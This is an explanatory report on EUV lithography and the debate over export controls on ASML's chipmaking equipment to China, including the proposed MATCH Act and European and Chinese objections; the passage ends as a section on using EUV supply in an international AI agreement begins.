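# EUV lithography as a lever for AI governance: ASML, Zeiss and the makers of the light source

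## What an EUV machine does and who builds it

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints circuit patterns on silicon using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Chipmakers use it for the finest layers of their most advanced chips, including the processors and memory that train and run AI models. Only ASML, based in Veldhoven in the Netherlands, sells the machines. It buys the mirrors from a single supplier, the German optics firm Zeiss, and builds the light source itself, largely in San Diego. Because so few firms are involved, a handful of governments can decide who gets a machine. The United States and the Netherlands already use that power to hold back chipmaking in China, and some researchers want to base an international agreement on AI on it.

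### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of dozens of patterned layers. For each layer, the factory (a "fab") lays a film of material over a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across and coats it with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. The wafer then goes into the lithography machine, or scanner. The scanner shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern at four times its final size, and projects a shrunken image of that pattern onto the wafer. A developer washes away the exposed resist, reactive gas etches the uncovered material, and the process repeats for the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, turning a blank wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps.

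The scanner exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time. Each rectangle, called a "field", measures 26 by 33 millimetres. To expose a field, the scanner sweeps a narrow strip of light across the mask while the mask and wafer move in step. The stage, a table that carries the wafer, then shifts to the next field. The field size limits how large a single chip can be, and the largest AI processors nearly fill a field. ASML builds its scanners with two wafer stages, so the machine can measure the surface of one wafer while it exposes another.

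ASML rates its current standard EUV scanner at 220 wafers an hour, or about 158,000 exposures in a month of non-stop running. A chip design with 20 EUV layers needs 20 exposures per wafer, so one scanner yields fewer than 8,000 finished wafers a month. A fab producing 100,000 a month needs at least 13 scanners, before allowing for downtime.

### Why shorter wavelengths print finer lines

Light spreads out when it meets a pattern about as fine as its own wavelength. A mask of evenly spaced lines splits the incoming light into several beams that leave at different angles, and the angles widen as the lines move closer together or the wavelength gets longer. The optics have to catch at least two of those beams to rebuild the image on the wafer. When the lines are too close together, only one beam reaches the lens or mirror, and it lights the wafer evenly instead of forming lines.

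Engineers put this into one formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which is roughly the width of one line. The numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the lighting, the design of the mask and the chemistry of the resist.

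For a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25. Lines at pitch p split the light into beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by wavelength ÷ p. The optics accept sines from −NA to +NA, a range of 2 × NA. The two beams needed to image the lines fit within that range only if wavelength ÷ p is no more than 2 × NA, so the half-pitch must be at least 0.25 × wavelength ÷ NA.

| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Wavelength ÷ NA | Floor (k1 = 0.25) | Rated half-pitch, with the k1 it implies |
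|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 143 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm (0.27) |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 41 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm (0.32) |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 25 nm | 6 nm | 8 nm (0.33) |

DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion is the older method. It puts a film of water between lens and wafer, which raises the aperture above 1, the limit in air. EUV light cannot pass through water, glass or even air, so an EUV scanner has to use mirrors in a vacuum, and its aperture is much smaller. This is why a wavelength 14 times shorter gives lines only about three times finer. In the table, DUV's rated half-pitch is already within a couple of nanometres of the floor, while EUV still has some room to improve.

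Labels such as "3 nanometre" on current chips are marketing names for generations of manufacturing ("nodes"). The "3 nanometre" label doesn't match any of these numbers, and no line on the chip has to measure three nanometres.

A chipmaker can print features smaller than a single DUV exposure allows by multi-patterning, exposing one layer several times with shifted masks so that the lines of each exposure fall into the gaps of the last. According to Neil Hacker's *How ASML took over the world*, manufacturers could make 22-nanometre features this way with 193-nanometre light by 2010. But every extra exposure requires another mask and more etching, and adds another chance of misalignment. Hacker estimates that EUV replaces three or four patterning cycles with one at the 7-nanometre node, and that a 5-nanometre chip made without it might take as many as a hundred different steps. More steps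 usually mean a lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The gap between DUV and EUV is therefore partly one of cost and yield, and its size for AI chips is disputed.

A leading-edge fab needs many DUV machines as well as many EUV machines. ASML says DUV machines print most of the layers in microchips, while EUV is reserved for the most intricate ones.

High-NA EUV, the newest version, has not yet reached mass production, and today's AI chips are made with standard EUV machines. High-NA machines print finer lines but expose only half as much area at a time, so a very large AI processor would need two exposures joined in the middle. Intel and Samsung plan to start volume production with High-NA in 2028, and TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, by 2030 or 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

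### The parts and their makers

An EUV scanner is about the size of a double-decker bus. According to Hacker, it has more than a hundred thousand components and ships in 40 freight containers, on three cargo planes and 20 trucks. Four groups of parts matter most for who controls it.

| Part | What it does | Maker |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer and mask stages, control software, final assembly | Moves wafer and mask in step; turns the modules into a working machine | ASML, Netherlands |
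| Mirrors | Collect the light, guide it to the mask and project the shrunken image | Carl Zeiss SMT, Germany |
| Light source | Makes EUV light by hitting droplets of tin with a laser | ASML's San Diego division, formerly Cymer |
| Drive laser | Supplies the laser pulses that hit the tin | Trumpf, Germany |

ASML mainly designs its machines and integrates their parts. It buys about 80% of what goes into them from roughly 900 suppliers of parts and modules. For many EUV components it has only one supplier, because the parts are too specialised to justify the cost of a second.

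ASML depends on Zeiss more than on any other supplier. It says in its risk disclosures that Carl Zeiss SMT, Zeiss's semiconductor arm, is its only supplier of lenses, mirrors and other critical optics. If Zeiss ended the relationship or could not produce them for a long period, ASML would in effect have to stop doing business. Zeiss's output also limits how many scanners ASML can build in a year. The two firms have an exclusive arrangement, and ASML owns a 24.9% stake in Carl Zeiss SMT.

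In 2012 ASML sold 23% of itself to its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, and the money helped it buy Cymer, its light-source supplier, for $2.5 billion. Trumpf remains independent, though its vice chairman, Peter Leibinger, has called ASML and Trumpf a "virtually merged company". The key measure of the light source is its power, the watts of usable EUV light that enter the scanner's optics. More power shortens each exposure, so the machine can process more wafers per hour.

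The Japanese firms Canon and Nikon still compete with ASML in DUV. Hacker traces their absence from EUV partly to a research consortium that Intel organised in 1997 around three US national laboratories. Its members admitted ASML but excluded the Japanese firms because they feared Japanese competition. Nikon continued working on EUV alone for some years, conceded in its 2013 annual report that the work had not gone to plan, and did not mention it in later annual reports.

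### ASML's size and its customers

ASML had total sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 and more than 44,000 employees. It sold 327 lithography machines that year, and only 48 of them were EUV: 44 standard and four High-NA, according to ASML's *Financial performance*, a chapter of its annual report. Those 48 brought in €11.6 billion, by the figures in Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which is nearly half of all the money ASML made from selling machines. Another €8.2 billion came from servicing and upgrades. (Servicing here means repair, calibration, software updates and spare parts for machines already installed.)

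heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170 million to €200 million for a standard EUV machine and around €350 million for High-NA. The standard price looks out of date. Subtracting four High-NA machines at €350 million each from the 2025 total leaves about €230 million for each standard machine, and in the third quarter of 2026 ASML took €4.1 billion for 17 EUV machines, or about €240 million each.

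ASML is growing fast, mainly because of AI. In October 2026, ASML (2026) forecast sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year. Three months earlier, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 DUV immersion machines in 2026. It planned to raise both numbers by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028, which would mean about 85 standard EUV machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. ASML now expects demand to exceed even this, and some customers are asking about orders for 2030. So every new EUV machine already has a willing buyer, which affects how much ASML loses by not selling them to China.

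Few companies buy EUV machines. TSMC, Samsung and Intel use them to make processors. Samsung, its South Korean rival SK Hynix and the American firm Micron use them to make memory. Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer, installed its first machine in December 2024. ASML's largest customer accounted for 24% of its sales in 2025.

AI developers depend on these buyers for processors and fast memory (DRAM). The processors need as many transistors as will fit into a field, and smaller transistors also use less electricity per operation, which matters a lot in a data centre with a fixed power supply. AI processors also need far more fast memory than ordinary computers do. Memory used to be less demanding to make than processors, but memory makers now print more and more layers with EUV and accounted for 46% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. A chipmaker without EUV can still produce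 AI chips by multi-patterning, as Chinese firms do, but this takes more steps and lowers the yield.

### The machine as a lever

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can cut others off. An EUV scanner contains several, since it can't print chips without Zeiss's mirrors or the light source from San Diego. A chokepoint becomes a governance lever when governments use it to change what others do, such as who can make advanced AI chips and on what terms. When the suppliers are in several countries, their governments may form a suppliers' group, in which states that make a sensitive technology agree on common conditions for exporting it. No such group exists for EUV. The best-known example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members have coordinated exports of nuclear material and equipment since the 1970s.

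ASML needs a licence to export EUV machines. It has no licence for China and has never delivered an EUV machine there. Chinese chipmakers can still buy some DUV immersion machines and other older equipment, and China made up 29% of ASML's total sales in 2025.

People who accept the ban on EUV disagree about what should come next. Supporters of the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, also want to deny China older machines, parts, and repairs to the equipment it already has. ASML and its allies in European governments would restrict only frontier equipment and let the rest of the trade continue. A third camp, mostly researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI, wants states to share control of the supply under an international agreement that gives access to countries that accept common limits on what they build.

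## The case for denying China tools, parts and repairs

Those who want to deny China more than EUV machines think the EUV ban worked but covered too little. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They spent more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026 and probably have more than 300 running, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). They use these machines with multi-patterning to make Huawei's Ascend processors, which much of China's AI effort depends on.

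The ban therefore kept EUV out of China and made Chinese AI chips more expensive, but it didn't stop China from producing them. Supporters of wider controls conclude that China should also lose access to the next-best machine, and to the parts and repairs that keep its existing machines working. The MATCH Act would write this into US law. Its lead sponsors are two Republicans, Representative Michael Baumgartner and Senator Pete Ricketts, and Democrats including Senator Chuck Schumer also sponsor it.

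### Why lithography, and why everything at once

China makes some of the tools a fab needs, but it is weakest in lithography. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints its 7-nanometre chips with immersion scanners from ASML and Nikon, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains. The Chinese firm SMEE has built its own scanner, but nobody has confirmed that a fab uses it in production. According to IO+, FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that DUV lithography is the easiest input to China's AI industry to control from outside.

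Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put the claim more strongly in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). He said that without these tools, China can't make its own chips and probably won't be able to for years. That overstates what a ban on sales could do, because the 300 or so machines already installed would keep running. Supporters therefore want to stop servicing those machines as well.

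The United States bars its own toolmakers, such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese fabs. The Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, even for machines they could no longer sell there, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Supporters of denial object to this difference on security grounds and because it favours foreign firms over American ones.

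If a ban covered only finished machines, a Chinese toolmaker could still buy foreign lasers, optics and power supplies, and use them to build machines that it cannot yet build from Chinese parts alone.

Supporters also want the controls to apply to whole companies rather than individual plants. Under the existing rules, a chipmaker can order a machine for an older fab that makes ordinary chips and later move it to an advanced one. The bill's sponsors say a company-wide rule would close that gap (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*, 2026).

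John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, adds a commercial argument. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. His committee compares chipmaking to solar panels and electric-car batteries, where China subsidised its producers until they dominated, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Close China Semiconductor Loopholes*. If he is right, ASML's sales to China now will lose it business later. But his argument assumes that China will learn to make these machines, so the case for denial depends on how much denial would delay that.

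Another reason for Congress to act by statute is that a president could not then lift the equipment controls without its approval. The Commerce Department updated its chip controls every year from October 2022 but has made no substantive update since December 2024, as ChinaTalk notes. The Trump administration has instead considered relaxing some of them.

### What the bill would restrict

Three versions of the bill are public. Baumgartner introduced the first, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), on 2 April 2026. Ricketts's version, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), followed on 13 April. Baumgartner then rewrote his bill for the House Foreign Affairs Committee's meeting on 22 April. The rewrite, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of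 a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time and relaxes several terms.

| | House bill (2 April) | Senate bill (13 April) | House substitute (22 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Allied licensing policy for sales to listed facilities | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
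| Servicing at listed facilities | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence |
| Immersion DUV machines | All, by name | All, by name | Through entries in the US control list |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | The same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

Under a presumption of denial, officials start from refusal but may still approve an application. Under a policy of denial, they refuse.

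All three versions combine two kinds of restriction. The first covers certain equipment and its components anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is. To deny China only what it cannot yet replace, officials would list tools for which China does not already make a comparable version in quantity. Under the Senate bill, a Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers outside China would be at least as happy to use it as to use the market leader's, and it is made in quantity if there are enough to meet 75% of demand from China and the other restricted countries.

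Each version also sets a minimum list. The two original bills include every immersion DUV machine, whereas the Netherlands now requires licences only for certain models. The bills also name several etching and deposition tools. The House substitute removes those names and relies mainly on existing control-list entries, though it directs officials to consider parts such as DUV light sources, optics and lasers.

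The second restriction covers almost everything that particular facilities might buy. It applies to Chinese plants that make advanced chips, to the plants of the listed companies, and to every Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, so the bill would cut off the supply of parts to firms such as SMEE. The House substitute no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker, but any of their plants that make advanced chips would still be covered. Existing plants in China that foreign companies own and run are exempt from the countrywide ban, so the Korean memory makers could keep supplying theirs.

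For these facilities, the bill covers every foreign product with any American content, and even products containing chips presumably made or designed with American technology. Few modern machines would fall outside that. The bill defines servicing equally broadly, to include training, remote troubleshooting and advice on good maintenance as well as repairs and updates.

The House substitute is ambiguous about servicing. Its main provisions require a licence but do not tell officials to refuse it. A later clause, on annual reports to Congress, requires officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". The phrase could refer to the presumption of denial in the preceding clause, or it could mean only that American and allied officials should treat applications alike.

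### What allies would have to do

Under the bill, the US government would start by negotiating with the Netherlands, Japan and other supplier countries, from the day it becomes law, to press them to adopt equivalent controls. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the 150-day deadline would fall at the end of May 2027 and the 240-day deadline in late August.

The later date would give Chinese firms more time to buy. ASML expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). ASML forecasts total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for 2026, so China's share would be roughly €9 billion. At that rate, ASML would sell China about €3.7 billion of machines and services in 150 days and €5.9 billion in 240 days. Some of that would be equipment the bill doesn't cover,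 but buyers who expected a ban would also order faster.

Under all three versions, officials would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the deadline. They would also have to certify that the allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls, so a government that refused to adopt them could not get the extra time.

If an ally missed the deadline, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls on that country's exports. It could claim jurisdiction over the machines through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Or it could restrict what foreign firms do with American parts, for example by forbidding ASML to put a light source from San Diego into a scanner for China. Once the ally adopted equivalent controls, Washington could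 lift its own, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its rules.

This step is more automatic in the House versions than in the Senate bill. Under both House texts, officials would either certify that every supplier country had complied or list those that had not, and the listing would trigger the controls. The Senate bill would require officials to certify, for each country, that they have exhausted diplomacy, that it has failed, and that further delay would materially harm national security. These extra findings would give an administration that disliked the policy more room to delay.

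### Progress through Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act on 22 April. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By early November the Senate's draft included the MATCH Act and two measures on AI chips, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats and expects to become Speaker in January, promised to work to keep those provisions. The White House commented on the drafting without endorsing the MATCH Act.

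Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last senator whose approval the sponsors needed, gave it on 3 December, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Negotiators had changed little in the bill apart from one notable concession to the toolmakers. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but the law would not forbid it outright.

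In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, got an AI chip measure removed from the annual defence bill during final negotiations. The MATCH Act has come through that stage, which makes it much more likely to become law. As of 5 December, Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear which deadline for allies remained. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, and the president had to sign it.

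The servicing concession did not satisfy the Dutch government, according to Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA* reports that Ricketts refused to change the bill to protect European industry.

### What the argument depends on

The supporters' case depends on China taking a long time to replace the tools, parts and repairs it is denied. Mast expects this to take years, and the House versions of the bill would expire after five years. If China could make good immersion scanners much sooner than that, ASML would lose its Chinese business for little gain. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the ban would speed up Chinese development.

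The case also depends on installed machines deteriorating without outside help. Zhang notes that chipmakers rely on ASML's maintenance and technical support to limit interruptions to production. If Chinese engineers could keep the scanners running without that support, the 300 already in China would go on making AI chips and the ban would only limit growth. The December concession weakens this part of the plan in any case, because a licence requirement leaves servicing to the administration's judgement. The bill's supporters wanted a statute partly because they did not trust that judgement.

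Finally, allied governments have to comply, or their companies have to obey Washington even if the governments don't. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, accepts that sensitive technology needs controls but told Bloomberg in June that they must be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. By December he was saying that his government would look for ways to resist the bill's application if it passed. The bill's fallback would then put ASML under conflicting pressure from Washington and The Hague, and the supporters are counting on it to follow Washington.

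## The case ASML, European governments and China make against wider controls

ASML, European governments and China all want Congress to drop the MATCH Act, but they want different things in its place. ASML would keep EUV machines out of China and continue selling older types of machine there. The Dutch government and the European Commission accept that some exports need controls, but say Washington has no right to decide what European companies sell. China objects to any attempt to withhold the technology.

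### What China is worth to ASML

Published figures for ASML's Chinese business differ because they mix total sales, which include servicing and upgrades, with system sales, which count only machines. In 2025 China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's €32.7 billion in total sales and 33% of its €24.5 billion in system sales. Some articles, including Techzine's *New U.S. law aims to halt ASML sales to China* and IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), apply the 33% to total sales, which overstates ASML's Chinese sales by about €1.3 billion.

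| Period | China's share | Share of what | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 29.1% | Total sales | €9.5 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | Machine sales | €8.1 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | Machine sales | €0.9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | Machine sales | €1.9 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | 20% | Total sales | €8.9 billion |

The two 2025 amounts differ by about €1.4 billion, roughly what ASML earned from servicing and upgrading machines in China. The quarterly figures vary a lot. ASML's sales to China, for example, more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

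China's share of ASML's sales is falling mainly because ASML is selling much more elsewhere. If the 2026 forecast holds, sales to China will fall by about 6%, while sales to the rest of the world will grow by more than half, to around €35.6 billion. That would exceed ASML's total sales in 2025, including those to China.

Chinese customers also help to pay for the research that keeps ASML ahead. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025. If its sales in China earned its average gross margin of 52.8% (the share of sales left after the cost of making the products), they brought in about €5 billion in gross profit. But ASML also returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, so it could have lost all its gross profit from China and still paid for its research, though with much less left for investors.

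Other buyers would take some of the machines, given the shortage ASML expects. Machines for making ordinary chips could be harder to sell. In 2025, ASML found that demand for them was weak outside China, but stronger Chinese orders made up the difference.

### Would a ban create a Chinese rival?

ASML's main argument is that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers. A new toolmaker needs customers who will put up with a poor machine while it learns to build a better one. A Chinese fab that can buy an ASML scanner has little reason to put up with one, because a lower yield could cost it far more than it saved on the machine. If ASML had to leave, Chinese firms could compete for a market worth up to €9 billion a year, and Chinese fabs would have to use their machines and help fix the faults. The firms could then spend some of that money on developing EUV, so a ban meant to protect the West's lead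 in older machines could weaken ASML's EUV monopoly.

The bill's critics add that chipmakers in China could take apart, modify and copy their ASML scanners if the company stopped maintaining them, IO+ reports.

ASML's executives leave open the possibility that a ban would have some effect. Finance chief Roger Dassen said in October that restricting immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it from building its own equipment, according to The Vanguard USA. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors that people had been discussing a Chinese competitor for 25 years and a major one was still unlikely. Losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese firms "a lot more motivation", he said, but they would still have a very long way to go (Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026)).

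If Fouquet is right, the acceleration argument is weaker than it first appears. Nobody has good estimates of the times involved, but suppose for illustration that Chinese engineers would need ten years to build a good immersion scanner if fabs could still buy ASML's, and eight years if they couldn't. The ban would then deny China new machines for eight years and make it independent two years sooner. A government that mainly wants to limit China's supply of AI chips in the near future should probably accept that trade, but one that wants lasting influence over who can make advanced chips has more reason to hesitate.

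It is also hard to tell how much the controls have accelerated China's effort, because some of the work might have gone ahead without them. The Shanghai toolmaker SMEE was founded in 2002, long before the EUV ban.

The Information reported in July 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, that an unnamed Chinese company had begun making an immersion machine, although analysts doubted that China could quickly produce many. If the report is right, the company almost certainly started work before the MATCH Act was introduced in April, while Chinese fabs could still buy immersion machines from ASML, so it didn't need a full cut-off to start. Earlier restrictions may still have encouraged it, including the EUV ban and the licence requirement that the Netherlands placed on some immersion machines in 2023.

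Comparing tools would be more informative. If losing access speeds up development, Chinese fabs should have switched to domestic machines sooner for the tools they could no longer import than for those they still could. Hiring, research spending and orders at Chinese toolmakers should also have risen above their earlier trend after each new restriction, mostly for the restricted tools. China's total spending on chips couldn't settle the question, because Beijing might have raised it anyway.

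Even this test is flawed, because Chinese firms can prepare for a ban before it arrives. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. If they already expect to lose access, a formal ban adds little urgency. A ban would still give Chinese toolmakers more customers, but the stockpiles would delay that.

A Chinese forecast also suggests that much of the effort would continue without a ban. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, told Zhang that he expects China's lithography industry to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030. He did not make this conditional on the MATCH Act (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*).

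Chinese state media often say that restrictions only make China stronger, as in Global Times' *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense*. If China's leaders were sure of this, they would have little reason to oppose the bill, yet they have threatened to retaliate. This may be because a ban would hurt Chinese chipmakers now and help Chinese toolmakers only later.

As ASML argues, a ban would probably speed up Chinese work on immersion scanners somewhat. But none of this evidence suggests that the faster work would make up for the time China would lose without the banned machines.

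### Europe wants to make its own decisions

The Dutch government's main objection does not depend on ASML being right about China. *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), an exchange of written parliamentary questions and answers from May, sets out the official position. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, said that the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns but that each country is responsible for its own export laws. Under EU rules, Dutch officials judge each licence application on its merits without singling out particular countries, whereas the MATCH Act would single out China and have officials refuse applications by default. Sjoerdsma also warned that such broad measures could reduce chip-equipment companies' revenue, weaken their market position and make trade less predictable.

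In June, Sjoerdsma took these objections to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and to members of Congress. He called the visit "exceptional", according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026).

The Dutch became more outspoken in November, once the bill looked likely to pass as part of the annual defence bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called measures that reach into other countries "unacceptable between partners". The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, repeated the objection in Beijing on 25 November. He and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, also issued a joint declaration supporting continued talks on export controls and semiconductors, according to Global Times.

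On 30 November EU trade ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said afterwards that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". France's trade minister said the EU would respond if the law affected European companies (The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*). Greer agreed to keep talking but pointed out that the bill had come from Congress, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The bill could also cover ASML's German suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf (UA.News' *Premier Holandii nazwał amerykański projekt ustawy o chipach skrajnie nierozważnym*).

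Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress themselves, which parliaments rarely do. One of them, Mpanzu Bamenga, had complained that a single American screw in a machine would be enough for Washington to claim control over it (Omroep Brabant, *Tweede Kamer wil Amerikaanse maatregelen tegen ASML van tafel krijgen*). The members wrote that the United States and the Netherlands depend on each other more obviously in semiconductors than in any other field, and that the bill would replace partnership with coercion (Omroep Brabant, *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*). They also argued that Washington risked damaging the technological lead it wants to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026).

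The Dutch cabinet sent its own letter soon afterwards. Rob Jetten, the prime minister, called the bill extremely unwise, and unnecessary given the existing rules. He said Europe and the United States had built their lead over China by working together. Reporters asked whether he would use ASML's position as leverage, since American chipmakers also depend on its machines. Jetten would not answer but ruled nothing out (Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*).

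One of the weaker arguments is Šefčovič's claim, reported by Global Times, that Europe's existing controls work and "there is no leakage". The bill's supporters mainly object to ASML's legal sales of machines to China, which better enforcement would not have stopped.

The difference between agreed and imposed controls is also less clear than Šefčovič suggests. The Dutch ban on EUV sales followed American pressure, and ASML reports that in November 2025 the EU added some Dutch controls, including those on immersion machines, to its own control list. European governments have accepted controls that Washington wanted, provided that they wrote the rules and issued the licences themselves, a choice they would lose under the MATCH Act.

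European critics also accuse Washington of applying its security concerns selectively. While Congress presses the Netherlands to give up sales of chipmaking tools, the US government has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds, according to IO+. Critics including European Parliament members Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange say this selectiveness could erode Europe's trust in American leadership on technology (IO+).

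A government could reasonably sell AI chips and withhold the scanners used to make them, because a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and goes out of date within years, whereas a scanner can make new chips for decades. Nearly all of the PAS 5500 scanners that ASML introduced in the early 1990s are still in use. It is harder to see why a sale that threatens national security becomes acceptable when the government takes a share of the money. But this criticism applies more to the White House than to Congress, which has also been considering curbs on AI chips.

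### China's objections and its means of retaliation

China's Commerce Ministry objected within days of a House committee approving the MATCH Act in April. It accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security and abusing export controls, and said the bill would disrupt global chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026). China has also called the proposal "technological terrorism", The Straits Times reports.

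China's best evidence is in the bill itself. The countrywide restrictions would depend on whether China can already make a comparable tool in quantity, which is a test of China's industrial weakness rather than the tool's military importance. The company-wide restrictions would also cover plants that make ordinary chips. The American reply is that the same advanced chips can serve civilian and military AI, so no control on the tools could affect only the armed forces. Even if this is true, the controls would hold back China's civilian industry.

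China's objection to laws that apply in other countries is weaker because, according to ASML, its own 2025 rare-earth rules covered products made abroad if they contained Chinese rare earths or used Chinese technology to process them.

Beijing has also prepared a legal response to the American controls. A 2026 decree allows it to retaliate against foreign laws that it considers unlawful and that apply outside the country that made them. Sjoerdsma (2026) told the Dutch parliament in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma* that the Chinese government plans to list foreign organisations and individuals who help to carry out such laws. Under China's new rules, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions risk heavy penalties (IO+). If Washington refused ASML a licence to service a Chinese fab, ASML would have to break either American law or its contract, and it could be penalised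 in China for breaking the contract.

China's threat to punish ASML probably works best before a ban takes effect, while ASML can still sell and service machines there and has a large business to lose. But Beijing also has reason to hold back during that period, because Chinese fabs need ASML's engineers. After a complete cut-off, China would have less reason for restraint, but ASML would also have less business there to lose.

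China's retaliation in other disputes has so far been limited. In August 2026 it responded to new restrictions from two US agencies by tightening controls on drone exports, opening a security investigation into imported office printers and copiers, and taking measures against seven American organisations (Xinhua, *China rolls out countermeasures against U.S. restrictive measures*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry called the response restrained and promised further measures if Washington added new restrictions (Global Times, *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*, 2026). The MATCH Act would hurt China far more than the US restrictions that prompted the August response.

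China's strongest leverage against the controls is its supply of raw materials. TrendForce reported in October 2025 that ASML's critical components depend on Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other products. ASML has been preparing for a shortage since early 2024, focusing on the magnets in its machines, and said in its 2025 annual report that customers had not yet felt any material effect. China also dominates the production of gallium and germanium, which go into some chips and optical equipment, and is a leading producer of antimony, which goes into ammunition and flame retardants.

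Under a trade truce with the United States, China suspended its 2025 rare-earth restrictions until 10 November 2026 and its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers until 27 November 2026. Both dates have passed, so only an extension or a new agreement would keep these measures suspended. The rare-earth restrictions would hurt ASML more directly than the ban on the other three metals, which applied to the United States. If ASML ran short of rare-earth magnets, it could deliver fewer machines to TSMC, Samsung and its other customers, and the supply of AI chips outside China would grow more slowly.

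## The case for placing EUV supply under an international AI agreement

Supporters of the MATCH Act and its European critics disagree about how much chipmaking equipment to sell to China. A third camp, mostly AI safety researchers and campaigners, wants to use the supply of that equipment to enforce limits on AI everywhere, including at American companies.

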